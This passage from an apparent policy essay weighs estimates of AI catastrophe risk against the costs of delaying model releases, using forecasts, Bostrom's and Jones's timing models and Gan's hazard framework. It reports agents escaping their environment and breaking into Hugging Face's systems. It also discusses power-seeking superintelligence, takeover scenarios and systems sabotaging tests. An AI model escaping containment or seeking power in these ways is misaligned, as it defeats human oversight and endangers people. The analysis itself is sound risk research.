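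Later forecasts have had the same problem. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most and experts less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an example. Its panel, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026, predicted the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that could already manage 3.1 hours.

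Experts also disagree widely with each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of experts thought this 81% likely, and another quarter thought it only 30% likely.

Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but the tournament offers little evidence that they also underestimated the risk of extinction. Participants who did better on the short-term questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters on the 2026 panel had raised their expectations of AI's importance by about twice as much as experts had, yet 70% of them still expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. A forecaster can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be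 right about what happens afterwards. But faster progress leaves less time for safety work, so a forecaster who arrived at 0.38% partly because AI seemed far away should now give a higher number.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best people at forecasting ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well they can answer conditional questions, such as how the result of an election would change the chance of a stock market crash. A company considering a release has to answer a conditional question, because it needs to compare the chance of catastrophe if it releases the model now with the chance if it waits. The difference may be a tiny fraction of either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists considered a disaster in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity,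 and answered many of the survey's questions under specific scenarios for AI progress. Even these answers are far less precise than a company would need for a decision about a single release.

### Whether advanced AI would seek power

Estimates from surveys and tournaments come with few reasons. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument that AI will seek power and disempower humanity in the process into six steps. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold.

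| Step | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power | 40% |
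| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Someone who thinks recent progress has made the first two steps certain would get about 10% by multiplying the other four probabilities.

The list makes it easier to find where two people disagree, but the final estimate is very sensitive to their judgements about each step. A one in three chance at every step gives 0.14%, and a nine in ten chance at every step gives 53%. These estimates are almost 400 times apart, though neither chance seems unreasonable for any particular step.

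Thorstad attacks the steps about alignment and power. People who defend them often start by observing that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants to cure cancer will do better with more money and computers, and will fail if someone turns it off. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the argument to work, an AI must want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that it is willing to disempower humanity. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour keeping options open, but Thorstad thinks their theorems don't establish this stronger claim either.

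Thorstad also doubts that mistakes in training would produce such an AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. When Thorstad suggested the plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model that can explain why an action is wrong may still take it if training has rewarded the result. Thorstad himself notes that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them. His criticism is a good answer to the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would almost certainly take over, but it doesn't show that the chance is close to zero.

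In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) asks what happens if the AI does want power and has no concern for people. He imagines a superintelligence that needs zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it from people or steal it. Stealing gives the AI its best outcome if nobody responds, but its worst if people punish the theft. The threat of punishment works only if punishing the AI would hurt people less than losing the zinc, because otherwise they wouldn't do it.

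Thompson then considers an AI too strong for people to punish. If people can still flee to a rival superintelligence, the AI will limit what it takes so that they stay. If they can't flee, it may still leave them enough to keep producing. Suppose it could either seize everything for a one-time gain of 300 units of zinc or tax people 50 units a year forever. If it values next year's zinc at 10% less than this year's, the tax is worth about 500 units and it lets people live. At a discount rate of 20%, the tax is worth only 250 units and it takes everything. Even an AI with no stake in people's future might pay them in advance, because it can't steal what they haven't made yet. The worst outcome therefore requires an AI that people can't punish, escape or persuade to think about the future.

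Thompson's model depends on people producing something that the AI can't get more easily without them. A superintelligence with enough robots might have no use for human miners, and the land they live on might be more useful to it than their work. The survivors would also live under a ruler they could never remove, and that permanent loss of control still counts as an existential catastrophe. The model is therefore a reason to think extinction is less likely, but a much weaker reason to think catastrophe as a whole is less likely.

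### What the Hugging Face incident adds

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their assigned environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The incident weakens Thorstad's reply that many examples of AI systems with the wrong goals involve very simple programs, such as one that collected keys in a game instead of opening chests. OpenAI's agents were far more capable, and they still did things nobody wanted. In terms of his analogy, they robbed a bank but didn't try to take over the world, and people stopped them before they did much damage. The incident came nowhere near the scenario that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described, in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond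 anyone's control.

How far the incident should move an estimate depends on how much more likely it was if AI is on course for catastrophe than if it isn't. Suppose the chance of such an incident by now was 90% in the first case and 45% in the second. Someone who started at 5% should then move to about 9.5%, and someone who started at 0.1% to about 0.2%. Both estimates roughly double, but they still differ by a factor of nearly 50. A sceptic might say that break-ins were just as likely either way, because badly supervised software often does damage. In that case the estimate shouldn't move at all.

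### The case against using these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think none of these methods produces a number that should guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that a good estimate needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. Astronomers, for example, can use physics to calculate an asteroid's path. Nobody has such a record or theory for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters rely on their own judgement.

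Good judgement is also hard to recognise when the event is so rare. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1% a year. After 20 years without a catastrophe, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, so a company can't wait long enough to find out which of them to trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a strong objection to a ban on AI training, but a weaker one to a company's decision to hold back its own model, because companies often cancel products on a hunch and don't have to prove to their customers that they were right.

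*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out an alternative to the idea of a coming superintelligence. It predicts that AI will change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology and reorganise their work around it. It also argues that people can keep control of very capable systems by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. It favours making society resilient to many kinds of harm over concentrating AI in a few hands to prevent one kind.

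The events of 2026 challenge parts of this view but don't refute it. AI can prove a famous theorem without waiting for a hospital or a bank to reorganise, so progress in mathematics isn't a good test of how quickly AI will change everything else. The Hugging Face incident is a better test of whether people can keep control. The barriers around the agents failed, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, but the damage was small and the company changed course, as they would expect with a normal technology. If agents kept escaping after developers had fixed the known weaknesses, that would be much stronger evidence against their view.

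Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* mentions discrimination, privacy and labour rights, and includes the complaint that the wording of Grace's survey promotes the idea of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise want policymakers to concentrate on problems that already concern the public. If attention is limited, it is fair to criticise how governments and newspapers divide it. But the neglect of present harms is not evidence about how large the risk of extinction is, and a company that delays a release can use the time to work on both.

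The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that ignoring the probability amounts to assuming that it is very low. AI Impacts argues that decisions about whether to rush or restrain a technology rest on guesses about the future anyway, so it is better to state the guesses openly. Uncertainty also tends to push the number up. Suppose that someone is 90% confident that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and it is 50%. For a calculation of expected value, the figure to use is

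(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 50%) ≈ 5.1%.

Nearly all of that estimate comes from the possibility of being wrong. To justify a figure near zero, someone has to be almost certain that the pessimists are mistaken, which is a much stronger claim than not knowing. The same reasoning would be fanatical if the chance that the pessimists are right were one in a billion, but 10% is far higher. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 5% as a measurement, but a company that puts the risk at zero because no measurement exists is making a worse mistake.

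### Whether money distorts the estimates

Companies that warn about AI also sell it, so many people distrust the warnings. Some see them as advertising, since calling a product dangerous implies that it is highly capable. Others think the companies are trying to distract people from present harms. According to Alexander, the most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which a few large companies persuade the government that AI is too dangerous for anyone else to build.

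Alexander replies that the company leaders were worried long before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a debate about the danger from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he was worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they would cooperate. Alexander also points to people outside the companies. Most of the researchers in Grace's survey are academics. Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

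This is convincing evidence that the leaders are sincere. AI Impacts also found in 2023 that researchers in industry and in universities both gave median estimates of at least 5%, which is hard to explain if the worry is a sales technique. But the motive behind a warning is little help in judging either the risk or a proposed rule. Sincere people can be wrong, and people who expect AI to be enormously powerful are more likely to start AI companies in the first place. A rule that its supporters honestly want for safety can still keep out smaller competitors.

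Money can also lead insiders to play down the risk, because employees with shares could lose money if the public or regulators become alarmed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. But the people who leave tend to be the most worried, so we can't tell from their estimates what colleagues who stayed would say if they owned no shares.

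Some current and former employees have given high numbers in public. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from September 2026:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave a chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, with no time limit.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

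These figures are hard to compare until they cover the same period. They can be converted into a hazard rate, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Williams's figure comes to about 33% a year. Hubinger's minimum, a 10% chance over ten years, comes to about 1%. Irving's figure can't be converted. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but he gave no number.

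Money can push insiders' estimates either way, so there is no simple way to correct them. Giving extra weight to people with less at stake makes more sense. But removing the effect of money would still leave a wide range, because academics and superforecasters also disagree with each other by a factor of more than ten. Researchers are closer to agreement on what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

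### What a range from 0.1% to 50% can support

Suppose a company can only narrow the chance of catastrophe to between 0.1% and 50%. That uncertainty doesn't undermine a rule giving catastrophic risk absolute priority, because the rule gives the same answer at any probability above zero. But the estimates don't support the rule either, since it would give that answer even at one in a billion. The company still has to know whether waiting makes catastrophe more or less likely, and the range doesn't help with that.

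In some cases, the risk can still be weighed against the cost of delay. The table uses the earlier example of a delay that costs $10 billion and a catastrophic loss of $8 quadrillion. It shows how much of the overall risk the delay must remove, after rivals have reacted, to be worth its cost.

| Overall chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Share of the risk that the delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
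| 0.1% | $8 trillion | 1 in 800 |
| 1% | $80 trillion | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10% | $800 trillion | 1 in 80,000 |
| 50% | $4 quadrillion | 1 in 400,000 |

If the delay removes more than 1 part in 800 of the risk, the company should wait, whatever the true chance of catastrophe is within the range. If it removes less than 1 part in 400,000, the company should release the model. The estimate affects the decision only between those two points, but many real decisions may fall there. For example, a delay that removes 1 part in 10,000 is justified if the overall chance is above 1.25%, so superforecasters and most AI researchers would give the company opposite advice.

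A risk ceiling works least well when the company states it as a probability. Suppose the overall risk is spread evenly over 1,000 releases and the limit for each is 1 in 10,000. At the bottom of the range of estimates, each release carries a risk of about 1 in a million and can go ahead, but at the top the risk is about 1 in 1,400 and the company must stop. A ceiling based on what a model can do, such as whether it can break out of a test environment, avoids this problem because the company can check it before a release. Someone still has to guess which abilities are dangerous enough to justify stopping.

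## What delay costs people alive today

So far, the cost of delay, C, has included only $10 billion in lost profit, but people also die while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them and even reverse ageing. If it could do this as soon as it was launched, about 31 million people would die because of a six-month delay. At $1 million per life, C would be $31 trillion.

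Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most detailed version of this argument for speed, although his earlier *Astronomical Waste* implied that even millions of years of delay could be worthwhile. Taking the person-affecting view, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody does.

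### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

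(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. In the first example, m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400, and the two qualities are equal. If superintelligence added only 20 years, m₁ would be 1/60 and the limit would fall to about 33%. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

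These limits are so high partly because the only alternative considered is never launching. Few people want that, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Someone who would accept a 50% risk from launching now rather than face certain death in 40 years should still prefer to wait five years if that would halve the risk.

### How long to wait

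Bostrom therefore adds time to the calculation. Suppose safety work reduces the risk by a fixed share, g, every year. The delay that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy is

t = (1/s) × ln[x(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)], with s = −ln(1 − g),

where ln is the natural logarithm and s is the continuous equivalent of g. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. With life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, it gives these delays:

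| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. At a starting risk of 50%, waiting barely reduces the danger if safety improves by 1% a year. If it improves by 90% a year, most of the danger is gone within two years, so there is little reason to wait longer. Rates of progress between these extremes favour the longest delays.

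The formula also gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that level is about 19%, whatever the starting risk. Another year of work would then lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about the same share of people would die during that year and lose their chance of a long life. The nine-year delay Bostrom supports would therefore still end in a launch with almost a one in five chance of killing everyone.

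The formula overstates the harm of short delays. A constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year would mean 200 million annual deaths among 8 billion people. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population, because most people have their riskiest years ahead of them. At that death rate, a six-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points.

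That is still far more than the $10 billion example required. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38%, like the median superforecaster, would see no net benefit in waiting six months, even if the wait removed the whole risk. Someone who puts it at 10% should wait if six months of work would remove more than about 4% of it. The disagreement about p matters much more once C includes deaths as well as profit.

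### Impatience, better lives and caution

Most people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year, so Bostrom applies a discount rate. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting shrinks the reward for a successful launch from 35 times an ordinary life expectancy to less than twice its value, which makes waiting more attractive.

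Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which favours launching sooner. Finally, he accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their remaining years. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. His formulas give the following results, where each of the last two rows adds an assumption to the row above.

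| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life after a launch | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 60 years of life after a launch | 33% | 19.5 years |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life after a launch is also twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life also counts for less | 61% | 8.4 years |

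The value of a better future has a limited effect on timing. With a 3% discount rate, the best delay in the table's example would be 3.6 years even if life afterwards were infinitely good, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. A higher discount rate can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards is good enough, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for it.

An average hides how much the best delay varies between people. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, but no discounting, someone with ten years to live should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

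### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety work may progress unevenly. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to practise on weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on superintelligence. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use its abilities in the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months at that stage, fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and very little after that.

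On these assumptions, the best plan is usually to pause for a few months to a few years once the system exists. It can even make sense to hurry before that point, to begin the most productive safety work sooner. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also considers what happens if developers don't know how dangerous their system is and can only test it. In his example, they run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing equals the remaining risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help, because developers can launch early after a series of passes and keep working after a series of failures. Developers lose that benefit if they fix the launch date in advance, perhaps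 to satisfy investors.

Bostrom's advice therefore doesn't support a company that opposes all delay. He favours speed while the company is building superintelligence, but patience once it could start selling it, when waiting would cost the most revenue. His plan also depends on the company being able to safely keep and study an untested superintelligence. If the system could escape or sabotage the tests, much of the danger would arrive before the pause began.

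### When more consumption is not enough

Jones is more cautious than Bostrom about some benefits of AI and almost as bold about others. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), he imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year it runs. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. This multiple rises as they get richer, because life becomes more enjoyable and an extra purchase adds less to it. Jones shows that society should keep running the AI until the multiple equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this example.

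How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, growth divided by risk is only 5, so society should never switch the AI on.

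Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking for permanently faster growth if the alternative is never using AI. Some of his cases add medical progress that halves the death rate and raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
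|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only about a sixth better than it is for the average American today, which is a poor reason to risk losing all the years that remain. By contrast, Jones can compare longer lives directly with extinction, because a person can die of cancer or because of AI, and only the total chance of dying matters. Unless γ is close to 1, most of the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on AI extending people's lives.

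Jones's choice, like Bostrom's first one, is between using AI and doing without it. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, allowed the economy to grow by 2% a year without AI, which weakened the case for taking large risks. He also tested a six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk by 5% or 10%. The pause was worthwhile only when extra consumption lost its value slowly, and even then only if the pause lowered the risk by 10% or society discounted the future very little. In the other cases, the loss from delayed growth outweighed the gain in safety.

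### Future people and the consent of the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusions reckless. He is especially troubled that Bostrom left out future generations, since Bostrom had spent years writing about how much their lives matter. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and leaves the impersonal view for later work. Häggström calls this passage a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while others use them to justify a race.

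Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse overall. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more complicated view. The paper also warns that its results don't by themselves support any policy, and lists ways that a badly designed pause could backfire. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it means a company can't cite the paper as Bostrom's verdict on what to do.

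Even a modest concern for future people lengthens the wait considerably. Under the basic formula, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, someone who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer would wait almost 20 years before launch instead of 9.4. This would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Future people might also want the benefits of AI. Jones found that if society hardly discounts the future and AI halves the death rate, it should accept a risk of extinction of more than 90%, since all later generations would live longer too. But this again assumes that the alternative is never using AI. People born in 2200 would lose little if the launch happened in 2040 instead of 2030, and they would never exist if it caused extinction. Their interests are therefore a reason to build safe superintelligence eventually, but they give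 us little reason to do it sooner.

Other critics base their objection on a footnote in which Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. With that reading, his first calculation supports killing 97% of people for certain if the other 3% each get slightly more than 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would consider that monstrous, yet a 97% chance of extinction seems even worse to anyone who cares about future people, because the survivors of a massacre could have children and rebuild.

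Bostrom answers that he meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later calculations include more of what people care about. He adds that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to go ahead is not, even for the same expected number of deaths, and that a massacre would treat victims and survivors very unequally.

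These replies deal with the 97% figure better than with the underlying problem. Under his basic timing formula, a launch can still be justified at a 19% risk, which amounts to 1.5 billion expected deaths. Jones acknowledges the same weakness in his own work, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would disagree and might accept less risk. Both calculations also leave out outcomes that some people might consider worse than death, such as living under a hostile superintelligence they could never remove.

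Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He suspects most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence.

Bostrom does consider some of the wishes people have for others. Grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He takes this as evidence that life remains valuable in old age. It is equally good evidence that people are reluctant to trade away life they already have, even for a large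 improvement, which counts against the gamble he describes.

Requiring consent doesn't automatically favour waiting, since people with fatal illnesses haven't agreed to a delay either. But the case for asking first is much stronger than in medicine, because a patient can refuse risky surgery without stopping anyone else from having it, while nobody could opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone.

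### Which products would save lives

Bostrom and Jones ask when to use a technology that could transform medicine. A company usually has to make a much smaller decision, and the revenue at stake may have little to do with how many lives that decision would save.

Suppose the $10 billion comes from putting advertisements in a chatbot. If the company waits six months, its shareholders lose the money, but society loses much less. Some of the advertisers would only have taken customers from each other, and the rest of the benefit is mostly extra consumption. Jones (2025) remarks in a set of slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that people who already live well need more years to enjoy their lives.

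A model for discovering drugs could be the opposite. If it led to a treatment that saved 100,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would mean 50,000 more deaths. At $1 million per life, the loss would be $50 billion, even if the company earned only $1 billion from the model. A company that looked only at revenue would rush the advertisements and delay the drug model.

But delaying the model by six months may delay the treatment by less. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, since new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. If hospitals can test only a few of the promising drugs they already have, finding more won't help anyone this year.

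A company might also be able to provide medical benefits without launching superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that specialised AI could produce important treatments, including ones that slow ageing. Far fewer people would then die while waiting for superintelligence. In his example, if people were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than they would face by waiting ten years today. A company that takes his argument seriously therefore has a reason to release a safe drug-discovery model quickly and hold back a dangerous general one.

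An ordinary quarterly release falls somewhere between these cases. Customers who wait three months for the new model can usually keep using the old one, so they lose only the difference between the two. For some programmers or scientists, that difference may be worth far more than they pay, but it is unlikely to amount to 1,400 years of life.

The company could reply that revenue from each release pays for the research that will eventually produce superintelligence. This is the best way to connect ordinary products with Bostrom's argument. If a release brought a safe superintelligence forward by one day, and this immediately stopped people from dying, it would save 170,000 lives. Valued at $1 million each, those lives are worth $170 billion, or 17 times the profit in the example. But the same revenue would also bring an unsafe superintelligence forward and leave a day less for safety work,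 so a company that counts the lives its revenue might save must also count this added risk.

The benefits and dangers of AI may also arrive at different times. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. AI has to automate almost all of the links before growth speeds up much, so the large gains could take a long time. But breaking one link may be enough to cause great harm, for example if someone hacks the financial system or a virology laboratory with an AI system that is exceptionally good at programming. A general model released this quarter could make such an attack possible years before AI cures the diseases that make delay so harmful.

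## How much safety a delay buys, and what customers give up

Holding a model back for six months makes nobody safer unless researchers use the time to find and fix what is wrong with it. The share of the risk that a delay removes, f, depends on safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. The earlier examples assumed a value for f. Nobody has measured it, and people who agree about the danger disagree sharply about its value.

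### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known how to use the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Amodei compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong and why. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities.

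The Hugging Face incident supports him, since researchers now have serious misbehaviour to study. But if superintelligence differs from today's models as much as today's differ from those of 2023, as his comparison suggests, much of what researchers learn in the extra year may not apply to it.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, doubts that a delay of a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research now and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much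 Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he recalls that he took Amodei to be proposing slowing to about 50 km/h, when the driver needs to stop.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks of AI very small. The criticism is fair, though Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement about research that nobody has done yet.

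Even if the sceptics are right, a short delay could have uses other than research. Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up longer-lasting controls.

Delaying one project may also do little to delay the danger. In Lifland's model, a six-week pretraining delay like Anthropic's postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day waiting period for new models, that would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The delay of a year or two that Amodei wants would take much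 stronger measures.

### How the danger adds up

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the possible benefits and drawbacks of such a delay. His main figures come from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The example covers the period between AI that fully automates programming and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly.

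Gan treats this danger as a hazard rate, measured per month rather than per year. If the rate is 1% a month for a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.12. The chance of catastrophe is slightly lower, because it can happen only once:

1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 11%.

A 75% chance of catastrophe leaves a 25% chance of avoiding it, so the cumulative hazard H satisfies e^(−H) = 1/4. This gives H = ln 4, or about 1.39.

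Some of the risk comes from running a model and builds up every month the model is in use. The rest comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Gan compares the two to the dangers of climbing a mountain, where each day in thin air is risky and so is each stretch of the climb. A company that slows down without learning anything still faces all the risk of advancing, and it spends longer running dangerous models.

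Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion:

hazard = (hazard from running + hazard from advancing) × e^(−S)

where S is the amount of safety knowledge. Each time S rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, the hazard halves.

In the example, regulation could also cut the risk from 75% to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China, and Gan uses this to estimate how quickly S grows. He represents the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, with the company's usual amount of safety research. A 40% risk means a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Waiting adds about 0.02, so the knowledge gained in the pause must shrink the original 1.39 to 0.49. Each month of research must therefore cut all later hazard by 8.3%, a rate Gan calls the fitted productivity.

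At that rate, six months of work removes about 40% of the risk. In the earlier example of a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, the delay would be worth $32 billion to people alive today. If rivals don't react, a company that weighs risk against $10 billion of profit should wait. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, six months would remove 5% of the risk and be worth $4 billion. In that case, the company should release the model.

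### Limiting both danger and delay

Gan's company starts by giving 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. A regulator wants to promise two things at once:

- **A risk ceiling.** The total hazard never exceeds about 4.9% a month, or 1.6% for each of three frontier companies.
- **A deadline.** No level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

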